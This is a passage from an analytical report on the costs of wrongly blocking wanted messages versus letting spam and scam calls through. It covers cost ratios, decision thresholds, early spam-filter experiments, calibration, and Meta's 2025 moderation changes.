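The evidence about phone calls is thinner. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions (member-owned banks), told the FCC in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2020) that two phone companies had blocked more than 100,000 of one credit union's calls. This happened between September and November 2019, shortly after the FCC allowed blocking by default.

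The credit union estimated this total by attributing busy signals above its usual rate to blocking. During the September incident, 6% of its calls met a busy signal, more than double the usual rate. In the October and November incidents, over 11% did, more than triple the usual rate. The inference is reasonable, and NAFCU called the total very conservative, but it is still an estimate in a lobbying letter. The total also counts calls rather than members, and one member may account for several.

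The harm depends on what the calls were about. Credit unions phone their members about data breaches, suspected fraud, loans and overdue debts, and NAFCU didn't say how many of the 100,000 calls were of each kind. If most were payment reminders, the blocking may have done little harm. If 1% were warnings about real fraud, 1,000 warnings failed to arrive. NAFCU pointed out that a burst of short calls from a toll-free number can trigger blocking, and that card-fraud warnings can follow the same pattern. Commsrisk adds that a filter could mistake such warnings for "wangiri" fraud, in which a scammer hangs up quickly, hoping the person will make an expensive return call.

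The public evidence on medical, school and public-health calls consists mostly of warnings. CU Times' *Credit Union, Banking Trade Groups Ask FCC to Delay Robocall Plan* (2019) describes a letter in which a coalition that included an association of healthcare administrators predicted that the FCC's plan would block urgent calls affecting people's health and safety. Later, in CUInsight's *Call blockers should provide redress mechanisms for legit calls*, another credit union group said that callers from the public health and safety sectors were reporting more and more blocked calls. Neither statement identifies a patient who was harmed.

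The blocking companies told FCC staff in 2020 that they knew of no case in which their programs had blocked an emergency call, but they would be unlikely to know, for the reasons given in the first section. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) reports in a footnote a phone industry group's statement that some public-safety calls already need troubleshooting before they connect. Without a record of past cases, anyone estimating the harm of blocking a hospital's call therefore has to rely on the call's purpose.

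### Pricing a missed unwanted message

An unwanted message that the filter misses takes some of the recipient's attention and carries a small chance of fraud. The figures for fraud are much better than those for lost mail, because fraud victims eventually find out that they have lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects their reports. The 2025 totals below come from Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 figures from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The last column shows each method's total losses divided by its approximate number of reports with a loss.

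| How the scammer made contact | Reported losses, 2025 | Fraud reports, 2024 | Share with a loss, 2024 | Median loss, 2024 | Mean loss, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | $1.1 billion | 284,659 | 19% | $1,500 | About $18,000 |
| Text | $639 million | 246,784 | 11% | $1,000 | About $17,000 |
| Email | $569 million | 371,651 | 11% | $600 | About $12,000 |

In its 2025 order, the FCC used the median loss among phone scam victims in 2023, $1,480, to show the harm that illegal calls do. It would be a serious mistake to use that figure as the cost of letting one call through, because nearly all scam calls fail. The median also doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses, so expected cost should be calculated from the mean, which here is 12 to 20 times the median.

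The call-blocking company YouMail counted more than 50 billion robocalls to Americans in 2025, according to *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more* (Kinetz and Linderman, 2026). Dividing total losses of $1.1 billion by 50 billion calls gives a rough cost of about 2 cents a call. Some robocalls are wanted and some scammers dial by hand, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For texts, $470 million in 2024 losses spread over some 19 billion spam texts a month comes to about a fifth of a cent each.

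These figures are too low because most victims never report their losses. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If the other victims lost as much on average, the true cost would be about 21 times as high, or 46 cents a call and 4 cents a text. That may be too high, since someone who lost $100,000 has more reason to report it than someone who lost $20. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's admission that underreporting of high losses in particular "is not well understood". People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, and the FTC's estimates of their true losses range from under $14 billion to nearly $120 billion, depending on the method.

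Unwanted messages take a little attention from every recipient. If an unwanted call takes 20 seconds and a person's time is worth $20 an hour, the interruption costs 11 cents. Over 50 billion calls, that would be about $5.6 billion, five times the reported losses to phone fraud, although many people let these calls ring without looking at them.

The risk of fraud also varies greatly by age. In 2024, people in their twenties said they had lost money in 44% of their fraud reports, compared with 21% for people aged 80 and over, but the older group's median loss was $1,650, compared with $417. For people aged 60 and over whose scam began with a phone call, the median was $2,210, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6% of older victims lost at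 least $100,000 each and accounted for 70% of the age group's losses. People over 80 are also the only age group that loses more to phone scams than to social media scams. A scam call to one of them may therefore cost far more than the average, even though most people of that age who report a scam have lost nothing.

### Cost ratios for three kinds of message

The cost ratio, written λ, is the number of missed unwanted messages that are as bad as one wrongly blocked message:

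λ = cost of a wrong block / cost of a missed unwanted message

Both costs have to refer to messages that look alike to the filter. For a bank's fraud alerts, that means comparing the cost of blocking a real alert with the cost of delivering a fake one. These alerts are a hard case because, according to FTC data, some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name.

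The next table shows costs for three kinds of message, again valuing time at $20 an hour. The values of p, h and q, and the seconds wasted, are assumptions. The fraud cost for unknown callers is the 46 cents calculated above.

The table assumes that one in 10,000 fake bank alerts succeeds, and it uses the average loss from impersonation scams in general. People filed about a million reports of these scams in 2025 and lost $3.5 billion. Roughly four in five lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), so the remaining 200,000 lost about $17,500 each on average. The expected fraud cost of one fake alert is therefore $1.75.

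| Message | Blocking a wanted one (p × h × q) | Delivering an unwanted one | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 5% × $2 × 50% = $0.05 | 3 seconds = $0.017 | 3 |
| Unknown caller | 10% × $50 × 30% = $1.50 | 20 seconds + fraud = $0.57 | 2.6 |
| Bank's fraud alert | 10% × $500 × 20% = $10 | 10 seconds + fraud = $1.81 | 5.5 |

The three ratios are surprisingly close, even though either mistake costs at least 100 times as much with a bank alert as with a newsletter. An operator can use a ratio to decide which mistake to risk when unsure, but not to decide how much effort to put into becoming surer. Bank alerts deserve far more of that effort.

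The ratios also change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Message | Changed assumption | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Only one issue in 100 contains anything that matters | 0.6 |
| Newsletter | Missing something that matters costs $20 | 30 |
| Unknown caller | Only reported fraud counts | 11 |
| Unknown caller | The recipient's expected fraud loss is ten times the average | 0.3 |
| Unknown caller | The recipient is waiting for a hospital to ring (p = 50%, h = $500) | 130 |
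| Bank's fraud alert | The operator uses the median loss of $700 instead of the mean | 80 |
| Bank's fraud alert | One fake alert in 1,000 succeeds | 0.6 |
| Bank's fraud alert | The bank has no other way to reach the customer | 28 |

For unknown callers, λ ranges from 0.3 to 130, a factor of about 400, and two of the three changes concern the recipient rather than the call. If a phone company applies one ratio to everybody, that ratio will be badly wrong for some customers. Adjusting it for age alone wouldn't fix this, because an 85-year-old who is at risk of a ruinous scam may also be waiting for a call from the hospital.

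Using the median loss for bank alerts raises λ to 80, and an operator who used that value would let through far too many fake alerts. The success rate of fake alerts matters just as much, and the rate used here is a guess. A bank could estimate it better by comparing how many customers report receiving fake alerts with how many lose money to them.

Spam researchers have mostly used their own judgment to decide how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through. Fawcett assumed about ten for illustration, and noted that the programmer Paul Graham in effect used two, by counting every word in legitimate mail twice. Fawcett argued that users should be able to tell the filter roughly how bad each kind of mistake would be, because only they know. Most people could do this by telling their phone, for example, that they are expecting a call from a hospital this week,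 though few could give a ratio.

### Who bears the cost

The recipient and the sender suffer nearly all the harm from a wrong block. In the Emerald Coast case, the law firm chose the filter, but a third party, its client, lost the appeal. When a phone company or mail provider runs the filter, it usually gets only an occasional complaint.

Missed scams bring operators much more trouble. In May 2026 the leaders of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee wrote to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to ask what they were doing to stop scams. Kinetz and Linderman also quote Eden Iscil of the National Consumers League, who said that companies won't go far enough "until they actually do feel some type of liability". If companies were liable only for missed scams, blocking would be the safer choice for them whenever they were in doubt.

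Operators have so far faced less risk from wrong blocks. In its 2025 order, the FCC declined to protect phone companies from liability for blocking numbers on do-not-originate lists, partly because it knew of no company that had faced such liability since 2017. This is weak evidence about blocking in general, since those lists cover numbers that no legitimate call should come from. Some companies can even earn money from wrong blocks. The FCC's 2020 staff report, as quoted by Commsrisk, describes a call blocker that asked for $500 a month to remove labels and blocks.

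One-sided complaints also distort how an operator weighs the two mistakes. In the running example, people report 25% of missed spam but only 2% of wrong blocks. An operator that weighted each complaint by the actual harm of the mistake would therefore behave as if λ were 0.02 / 0.25, or 8%, of its real value. For the bank alert, λ would fall from 5.5 to 0.44, so the operator would treat letting a fake alert through as worse than blocking a real one.

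The main counter-argument is that users abandon services that lose their mail. Fawcett suggests that missing even one important message may make a user reconsider whether filtering is worthwhile. That reaction is reasonable, because someone who finds one lost email has good reason to suspect others. If people discover only one lost email in fifty, each discovery represents fifty losses, and users who reacted to all fifty would more than correct the distortion.

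However, the user in the running example would discover a lost message only about once in three years but would see 97 unwanted ones every year. Someone who did leave would have trouble choosing a better service, since operators don't publish comparable error rates. Employees can't leave their employer's filter without leaving the job. Senders have no such power. A clinic, for example, can't switch its patients to another phone company. Fawcett offers no figures on how many users leave, so the size of this effect is unknown.

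Phone companies don't block every call they suspect. The 50 billion robocalls that reached Americans in 2025 are evidence of that. The companies are probably still somewhat cautious because US regulators long prohibited them from blocking calls at all. AT&T also spends money calling suspicious numbers before blocking them, which it wouldn't do if it were indifferent to wrong blocks. The pressure to block too much is probably strongest for messages the recipient isn't expecting, such as a bank's warning about a fraud the customer hasn't noticed.

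## Setting the threshold for each action

An operator that has a cost ratio also needs to estimate how likely each message is to be unwanted. A short formula then determines whether to block the message. Making the estimate accurate enough for the formula to work is harder than applying the formula.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let u be the probability that a message is unwanted. Delivering an unwanted message costs 1 unit, blocking a wanted one costs λ units, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is therefore u for delivering the message and λ(1 − u) for blocking it.

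The filter should block when blocking costs less:

λ(1 − u) < u

λ < u + λu

u > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side of the last line is the threshold. It is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.9 when λ is 9, and 0.999 when λ is 999. This means the filter should block a message only if the message is more than λ times as likely to be unwanted as wanted.

Suppose a message has a 95% probability of being unwanted, and blocking a wanted message is λ times as bad as delivering an unwanted one. If λ is 9, the expected loss is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 from blocking and 0.95 from delivering, so the filter should block the message. If λ is 999, the expected loss from blocking rises to 999 × 0.05, or about 50, while the expected loss from delivering is still 0.95, so the filter should deliver it.

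Here are the thresholds for some of the cost ratios in the previous section:

| Message | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 3 | 0.75 |
| Unknown caller | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| Unknown caller, recipient at ten times the average fraud risk | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Unknown caller, recipient waiting for a hospital to ring | 130 | 0.992 |
| Bank's fraud alert | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| Bank's fraud alert, operator guided by complaints | 0.44 | 0.31 |

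The last row shows how harmful it can be to rely on one-sided complaints. An operator that weighs mistakes by the complaints it receives would block a bank alert with a 31% chance of being fake, even though the alert is more than twice as likely to be real as fake.

### The experiments that tied cost ratios to actions

The thresholds 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 come from early research on spam filters that learn from examples. Mehran Sahami and colleagues used 0.999 in 1998. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues argued in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000) that the right value depends on what happens to a blocked message.

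If the filter only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox, they set λ at 1, since neither mistake is much worse than the other. If it returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they set λ at 9 to allow for the sender's extra work. The request could include a simple riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to defeat automated replies. If the filter deletes the message, they kept Sahami's value of 999, because most users would consider losing a legitimate message unacceptable. They chose these values by judging how people would feel and didn't measure any actual harm.

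To compare a filter with having no filter at all, they defined the total cost ratio:

total cost ratio = N_S / (λ · n_LS + n_SL)

N_S is the number of spam messages, n_LS is the number of legitimate messages the filter blocked, and n_SL is the number of spam messages it let through. The top of the fraction is the cost of having no filter, when every spam message arrives and no legitimate message is lost. The bottom is the cost of the filter's mistakes. The filter is worth having only if the ratio is above 1.

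In the running example, the filter misses 8,000 of 400,000 unwanted messages and wrongly blocks 1,200 wanted ones. Its total cost ratio is about 43 when λ is 1, 21 when λ is 9, and 0.33 when λ is 999. The break-even value of λ is the number of unwanted messages the filter blocks for each wanted one, here 392,000 / 1,200, or about 327. An operator that knows the wanted share of its blocked messages can therefore calculate the λ at which the filter becomes worthless.

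The researchers tested their filters on Ling-Spam, their collection of 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos had received. They split the collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

Their main filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which checks which words a message contains and combines the evidence from each as if the words were independent. They compared it with a memory-based filter, which looks for the most similar past messages, and with the keyword rules in Microsoft's Outlook 2000. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues repeated the test without the memory-based filter in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), using 1,099 messages from Androutsopoulos's own mail.

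The table gives the best result for each kind of filter. The number of wanted messages blocked follows from the published percentages.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on Ling-Spam: spam caught | 82% | 78% | 64% |
| Naive Bayes on Ling-Spam: wanted messages blocked | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes on Ling-Spam: total cost ratio | 5.41 | 3.82 | 2.86 |
| Memory-based filter on Ling-Spam: total cost ratio | 5.35 | 2.99 | 2.22 |
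| Outlook rules on Ling-Spam: total cost ratio | 1.84 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Naive Bayes on personal mail: total cost ratio | 4.95 | 2.83 | 0.15 |
| Outlook rules on personal mail: total cost ratio | 2.01 | 1.40 | 0.04 |

The figure of 2.86, which makes naive Bayes look safe enough to delete mail, comes from the best of 14 settings. The researchers varied the number of words the filter used from 50 to 700, and when λ was 999, it beat having no filter only at 300 words. At every other setting, it blocked at least one wanted message. One such mistake counted as much as 999 missed spam messages, and the collection contained only 481, so a single mistake made the filter worse than having none.

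In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues pointed out that a real user would be unlikely to find exactly the right setting, and concluded that the filter was not viable when it deleted blocked mail. On personal mail, no setting beat having no filter when λ was 999, and even the best one blocked about three of 618 wanted messages. The memory-based filter did better on Ling-Spam and stayed above break-even over several neighboring settings, though the researchers warned that it needed great care to configure. In a 2001 follow-up, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues dropped the deletion scenario because naive Bayes was unstable in it.

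The collection was also too small to show that any filter was safe enough to delete mail. At its best setting, naive Bayes caught about 306 spam messages, so with λ at 999 it would be worse than no filter if it blocked more than about one wanted message in 7,900. By the rule of three from the section on published error rates, showing an error rate that low would take nearly 24,000 wanted messages without a mistake, and the collection had only 2,412.

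These scores are out of date, since the filters are 26 years old and were trained on a few thousand messages at most, but the method still applies. An operator can choose λ for an action, calculate the threshold, count both kinds of mistake and check whether the total cost ratio is above 1.

### A policy with several thresholds

Androutsopoulos and colleagues compared each action only with delivering the message. When a filter can choose among several actions, as most can, the threshold for a severe action depends on the next milder one.

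To build such a policy, an operator has to estimate what each action costs if the message is wanted and what it costs if the message is unwanted. The expected cost of an action is:

(1 − u) × cost if wanted + u × cost if unwanted

The filter takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost. The costs below are invented, again in units of one missed unwanted message:

| Action | Cost if wanted | Cost if unwanted | Cheapest when u is |
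|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0 | 1 | Below 0.5 |
| Label | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.905 |
| Junk folder | 6 | 0.1 | 0.905 to 0.9989 |
| Delete | 100 | 0 | Above 0.9989 |

A warning label on a wanted message does some harm, because some recipients will ignore the message. A label also leaves most of the harm of an unwanted message in place, because some recipients will ignore the warning.

A more severe action is justified when the probability that a message is unwanted exceeds r / (r + 1), where r is the extra harm the action does if the message is wanted, divided by the harm it avoids if the message is unwanted. Sending a message to the junk folder instead of labeling it adds 5.7 units of harm if the message is wanted and avoids 0.6 if it is unwanted. This makes r 9.5, so the threshold is 9.5 / 10.5, or 0.905.

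A filter should delete a message only if deletion has a lower expected harm than the junk folder, which already prevents most of the harm from spam. Deleting the message instead saves only another 0.1 units of harm if it is spam and adds 94 if it is wanted, so the ratio is 940 and the threshold is 0.9989. Comparing deletion only with delivery gives a threshold of about 0.99, because wrongly deleting a message is 100 times as bad as delivering spam. A filter using that lower threshold would delete a message with a 99.5% probability of being unwanted, even though deletion has an expected harm of 0.5 units and the junk folder about 0.13.

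Adding a mild action, such as a label, also reduces blocking. Without the label, this filter would start using the junk folder at 0.87 instead of 0.905. For phone calls, asking the caller a question can play a similar role, with the costs adjusted for callers who hang up.

An operator can also vary the thresholds by recipient. A phone could let its owner choose between "I'm expecting an important call" and "Be stricter with strangers", then convert the choice into a cost ratio.

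### Rules that no score may override

For some messages, λ is so high that no operator could show a filter to be accurate enough to block them. If missing a call back from the emergency services were a million times as bad as answering a nuisance call, the threshold would be 0.999999. To show that scores this high were reliable, the operator would need about three million calls with such scores, all of them unwanted. It is better to let these calls through whatever their score, as an iPhone does after its owner calls emergency services.

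A similar rule should let known contacts through. Androutsopoulos and colleagues measured how much mail this would protect. They assumed that after five messages from the same person, the recipient would have added that person to the address book. Of 1,182 legitimate messages saved over three years, 564, or 48%, would then have bypassed the filter. (They left these messages out of their test on personal mail, so its scores describe only the mail that the filter would have had to judge.)

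Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, suggested building the list automatically from every address the user has ever written to. He also warned against being especially strict with everyone else, since an old friend may write from a new address. Similarly, the clinic's receptionist may phone from a number the patient hasn't saved.

Operators should add exceptions for messages the recipient has just requested, such as a password-reset email or a reply to a question. Scammers will try to exploit any exception by impersonating a trusted sender, so it should apply only after the system has verified the sender. If a language model does the filtering, ordinary software should apply the exceptions before the model classifies the message, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

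Fixed rules can also block. A call that displays a number from which no legitimate call should come doesn't need a score.

### When a score of 95% does not mean 95%

The threshold formula works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the messages it scores at 95% are unwanted. To check this, an operator can group messages with similar scores and count how many in each group were unwanted. For blocked messages, this requires a method such as releasing a random sample, because the operator otherwise rarely learns whether they were unwanted.

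A filter can rank messages well from least to most suspicious and still be badly calibrated. If only 80% of the messages it scores at 95% are unwanted, the operator can correct this by treating that score as 80%. The correction works only while the filter and its traffic stay the same.

Naive Bayes filters tend to be overconfident because they count related evidence more than once. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" indicated a 97% chance of spam and "sexy" a 99% chance. He calculated that an email containing both, with no other evidence, would have a 99.97% chance. That is correct if the two words occur independently, but if nearly every email with "sexy" also contains "sex", the true figure is close to 99%. With λ at 999, the filter would delete the email at an expected cost of about 10, compared with about 1 for delivering it.

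Graham treated mail scoring above 0.9 as spam but said the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few emails scored in the middle of the range. The extreme scores were probably justified in part, since spam in 2002 was easy to recognize. But they probably also came partly from double counting evidence, which can push a wanted message's score above even a high threshold.

Calibration also fails when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose a filter was calibrated when 40% of messages were unwanted, and that share falls to 4%. The content of a message still provides the same evidence, but spam is now much rarer to begin with. The correction is easiest in odds:

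new odds = old odds × (new odds of any message being unwanted / old odds of any message being unwanted)

A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds of any message being unwanted have fallen by a factor of 16, from 0.667 (40 to 60) to 0.0417 (4 to 96). Dividing 19 by 16 gives this message odds of about 1.19 to 1, or only a 54% probability of being unwanted. With λ at 9, the expected loss is now 4.1 from blocking it and 0.54 from delivering it. To get the same protection as before, the operator must raise the threshold on the old scores from 0.9 to about 0.993.

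This can easily happen when one filter sits behind another. If an employer puts the running example's filter behind a mail provider's equally good one, only about 1.3% of the messages that reach it are unwanted. A message that the second filter scores at 95% would have roughly a 28% chance of being unwanted. The true figure could differ, because unwanted messages that have already passed one filter aren't typical.

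Changes this large occur in ordinary mailboxes too. In the month-long trial that Fawcett cites, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. A message with a 95% chance of being spam on the day with the most spam would have had about a 50% chance on the day with the least. Fawcett also combined one person's spam from 2002 with another's legitimate mail and got weekly shares from about 67% to 99%, though this is only an illustration because nobody received that mixture. Fawcett concluded that "no fixed prior will be correct". The prior is the share of mail assumed to be spam, and Fawcett suggested tracking it with an average that gives recent mail more weight.

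Graham left the share of mail that is spam out of his formula because, as he explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), it fluctuated too much, even from hour to hour, to be worth using. Leaving it out in effect assumes that half of all mail is spam. If only 4% of someone's mail was spam, a message that scored 0.9, Graham's threshold, would actually have had about a 27% chance of being spam.

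The words that indicate spam also change. Fawcett found that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" surged in one week of 2002 during a wave of money-transfer scams, though neither had been a strong sign of spam before. If a filter keeps relying on such words after a wave has passed, it will overestimate the chance that ordinary mail containing them is spam. Spammers also change their wording deliberately to get past filters.

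Scores can be calibrated on average but wrong for a particular group of senders. Suppose that a filter gives each of 10,000 calls a 95% chance of being unwanted, and that 500 of them are wanted, as the score predicts. If 600 of the calls come from clinics and patients want 400 of those, a clinic's call with this score has only a 33% chance of being unwanted. The operator could find this error by checking calibration separately for different kinds of sender, but would need enough calls of each kind.

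### Using a language model's stated confidence

A language model can read a message and give a percentage chance that it is unwanted. An operator shouldn't put that percentage straight into the threshold formula, because the model generates it as text and nothing guarantees that 95% of the messages it rates at 95% are unwanted.

Companies are already acting on language models' confidence. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta says it uses the models to take posts out of human reviewers' queues when it is "highly confident" that the posts break no rule. It also says the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. These are encouraging signs of accuracy, but Meta gave no figures comparing the models' confidence with how often they were right.

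A single accuracy figure isn't enough to set a threshold. A 2026 study of abusive comments on Facebook used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and manual checks put accuracy at about 79%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. An operator would also need to know whether the models were right more often when they expressed more confidence.

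An operator should check a model's ratings against a sample of messages, as with any other filter. If it samples 4,000 messages that the model rated 99% likely to be unwanted and finds that 3,800 were, it should treat that rating as 95%. Under the policy above, 95% is high enough to send a message to the junk folder but not to delete it. If the model gives the same 99% rating to obvious scams and merely suspicious mail, this correction can't separate them, and the operator needs other evidence.

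High thresholds also require a lot of data. Even if every sampled message with the top rating was unwanted, the operator would need about 3,000 of them to support a probability of 99.9%. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt. The test should also include messages written to fool the model, such as a scam email written as if the recipient had asked for it.

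### What happened when Meta required more confidence

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided to require more confidence before removing posts. This is the best-documented recent case of a large operator raising its thresholds, though Meta made other changes at the same time. The case applies only partly to silent filtering because the posts were public and users could often appeal.

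Meta had already admitted to removing too much. Northeastern University's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* quotes Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, as writing that "our error rates are too high". Meta later estimated that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks.

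At that rate, Meta made between four and nine correct removals for each wrong one. By the break-even rule above, these removals did more good than harm only if a wrong removal was less than four to nine times as bad as leaving up a post that broke the rules. The removals that the systems were least sure about must have been wrong more often than average, so there was a reasonable case for leaving more of those posts up.

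Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. While it worked on systems that made too many mistakes, it switched them off. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports. It kept looking proactively for illegal and severe content, and kept hiding milder material, such as bullying, from teenagers. Applying the cost model would lead to roughly the same choices, since a missed post does more harm when the violation is severe or the viewer is young.

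Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The company then began publishing worldwide figures, estimated by having people check samples of removed posts. From July to September 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92% respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

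About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta also said its mistakes were less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which is true but uses the most flattering denominator. The EU figures discussed earlier, which give Facebook 96% precision for the second half of 2025, cover only automated moderation in Europe.

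Critics argue that Meta made fewer mistakes mainly because it removed less. SMEX, a digital rights organization, made this argument about the first report, and Social Media Today, a trade news site, made it about a later one. Their case is strong for the first few months. Total removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, and halving removals would halve mistakes if the share of removals that were wrong stayed the same. But for mistakes to fall by 75%, that share would also have to halve, unless removals in the United States fell by more than half. The later improvement was therefore probably at least partly real.

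What happened to harmful content is harder to establish. Meta publishes its prevalence, which is the estimated share of views that go to content breaking a particular rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
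|---|---|---|
| Oct – Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan – Mar 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Jul – Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labeled samples |
| Oct – Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Apr – Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also attributed an increase between April and June 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. By its own account, removing fewer acceptable posts meant that people saw more violent ones. But the new thresholds can't explain all of the threefold rise over the whole period, because Meta also changed how it measured prevalence, and the news changed too.

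SMEX raises a more basic problem with these figures. Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, so a post that once counted as harmful may no longer count. Prevalence can then stay the same while people see more content that the old rules banned.

Outside studies found large increases in abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's policy change (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews. The models' mistakes probably don't explain this fourfold rise, since they would have had to be much more common in the second period. But a new president also took office in January 2025, and without a comparison group the study can't separate the effect of Meta's policies from the effect of a more heated political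 climate.

Ultraviolet and two other campaign groups surveyed 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, and 72% said they saw more hate aimed at protected groups. The survey is useful evidence about the people most exposed to such posts, but it can't separate the effect of thresholds from the effect of the looser rules on hate speech.

The effects may also differ between countries. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, an April 2025 statement, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized the company for announcing the changes "hastily". It asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would do more damage in places such as war zones.

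To judge whether the new thresholds are better, Meta would have to count how many more harmful posts it leaves up for each wrong removal it avoids. If that number is smaller than the cost ratio λ, the change is worthwhile. The published figures don't allow this calculation, because Meta counts mistakes in posts and harm in views, and it has not published a value for λ.

### Are wrong blocks a rate or a list of bugs?

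Graham objected to trading wrong blocks against missed spam. He regarded catching more spam as optimization and reducing wrong blocks as debugging. A programmer who finds a bug looks for its cause rather than deciding how many bugs to accept for a faster program.

Graham's spam filter had blocked five out of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%. One was from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capital letters. The filter counted each capitalized word as separate evidence, so the email looked like a Nigerian scam. Graham's remedy was to treat the capitals as a single feature of the email. That could let this email and others like it through without admitting much more spam, whereas a higher threshold would admit more spam of every kind.

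According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug caused its wrong removals to more than double for a very brief period in late 2025. The right response was to fix the bug, but an operator that looked only at its quarterly error rate could easily have missed the problem.

A filter still needs a threshold while programmers debug a mistake, because it has to keep handling new messages, and some wanted messages will always resemble spam. If no number of missed spam messages could justify a wrong block, λ would be infinite and the threshold would be 1, so the filter would block only messages with a spam probability of 1. Graham instead used a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a λ of 9. This is close to his estimate that most people would find a lost email roughly ten times as bad as a spam message in the inbox. He also wanted every filter to have a "knob" that reduces wrong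 blocks but lets more spam through.

Debugging also depends on finding the mistakes. Graham wrote the filter and received the mail, so he could recognize a party reminder in his spam. A phone company can't tell which blocked calls its customers wanted, so it will know of few bugs even if its filter is bad.

Graham also argued that wrongly blocking a message becomes more dangerous as filters improve, because users stop checking what the filter catches. In the clinic example, wrongly sending an email to the junk folder cost $9 when 40% of patients found it in time, and would cost $15 if nobody looked. That increase would raise a λ of 9 to 15, and the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.94. An operator whose filter has improved should check whether people still open their junk folders before using the improvement to block more mail.

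## What to tell the recipient

A blocked message does less harm if the recipient finds it in time, so the filter's operator has to decide how much to tell recipients about what it blocks. They can't recover a message they don't know was blocked, but notifying them of every block would leave them sorting their own spam again.

### Five designs and what they cost

The user in the running example has about 4,800 blocked messages a year, and 15 of those are wanted. The table compares five ways of telling that user about them, under these assumptions:

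- Reading an entry in a list takes two seconds. Dealing with an alert takes ten, because it interrupts something else.
- The user recognizes every wanted message they see.
- The user opens the list only when an expected message hasn't arrived. That happens 20 times a year, takes a minute each time and turns up five wanted messages.
- The tenth of blocks that the filter was least sure about contains 80% of its mistakes.

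| Design | What the user reads in a year | Time spent | Wanted messages recovered | Time per recovered message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | None | About one every three years, by luck | – |
| A list the user can open | 20 searches | 20 minutes | 5 | 4 minutes |
| A periodic summary of every block | 4,800 entries | 160 minutes | 15 | 11 minutes |
| An immediate alert for every block | 4,800 alerts | 13 hours | 15 | 53 minutes |
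| A summary of doubtful cases only | 480 entries | 16 minutes | 12 | 80 seconds |

A list of filtered messages takes none of the recipient's time until they open it. It works well for a message they are waiting for, such as a password reset, but it doesn't help with one they don't expect, such as the clinic's email.

Alerting the user to every block means 13 interruptions a day, which brings back much of the nuisance that the filter removed.

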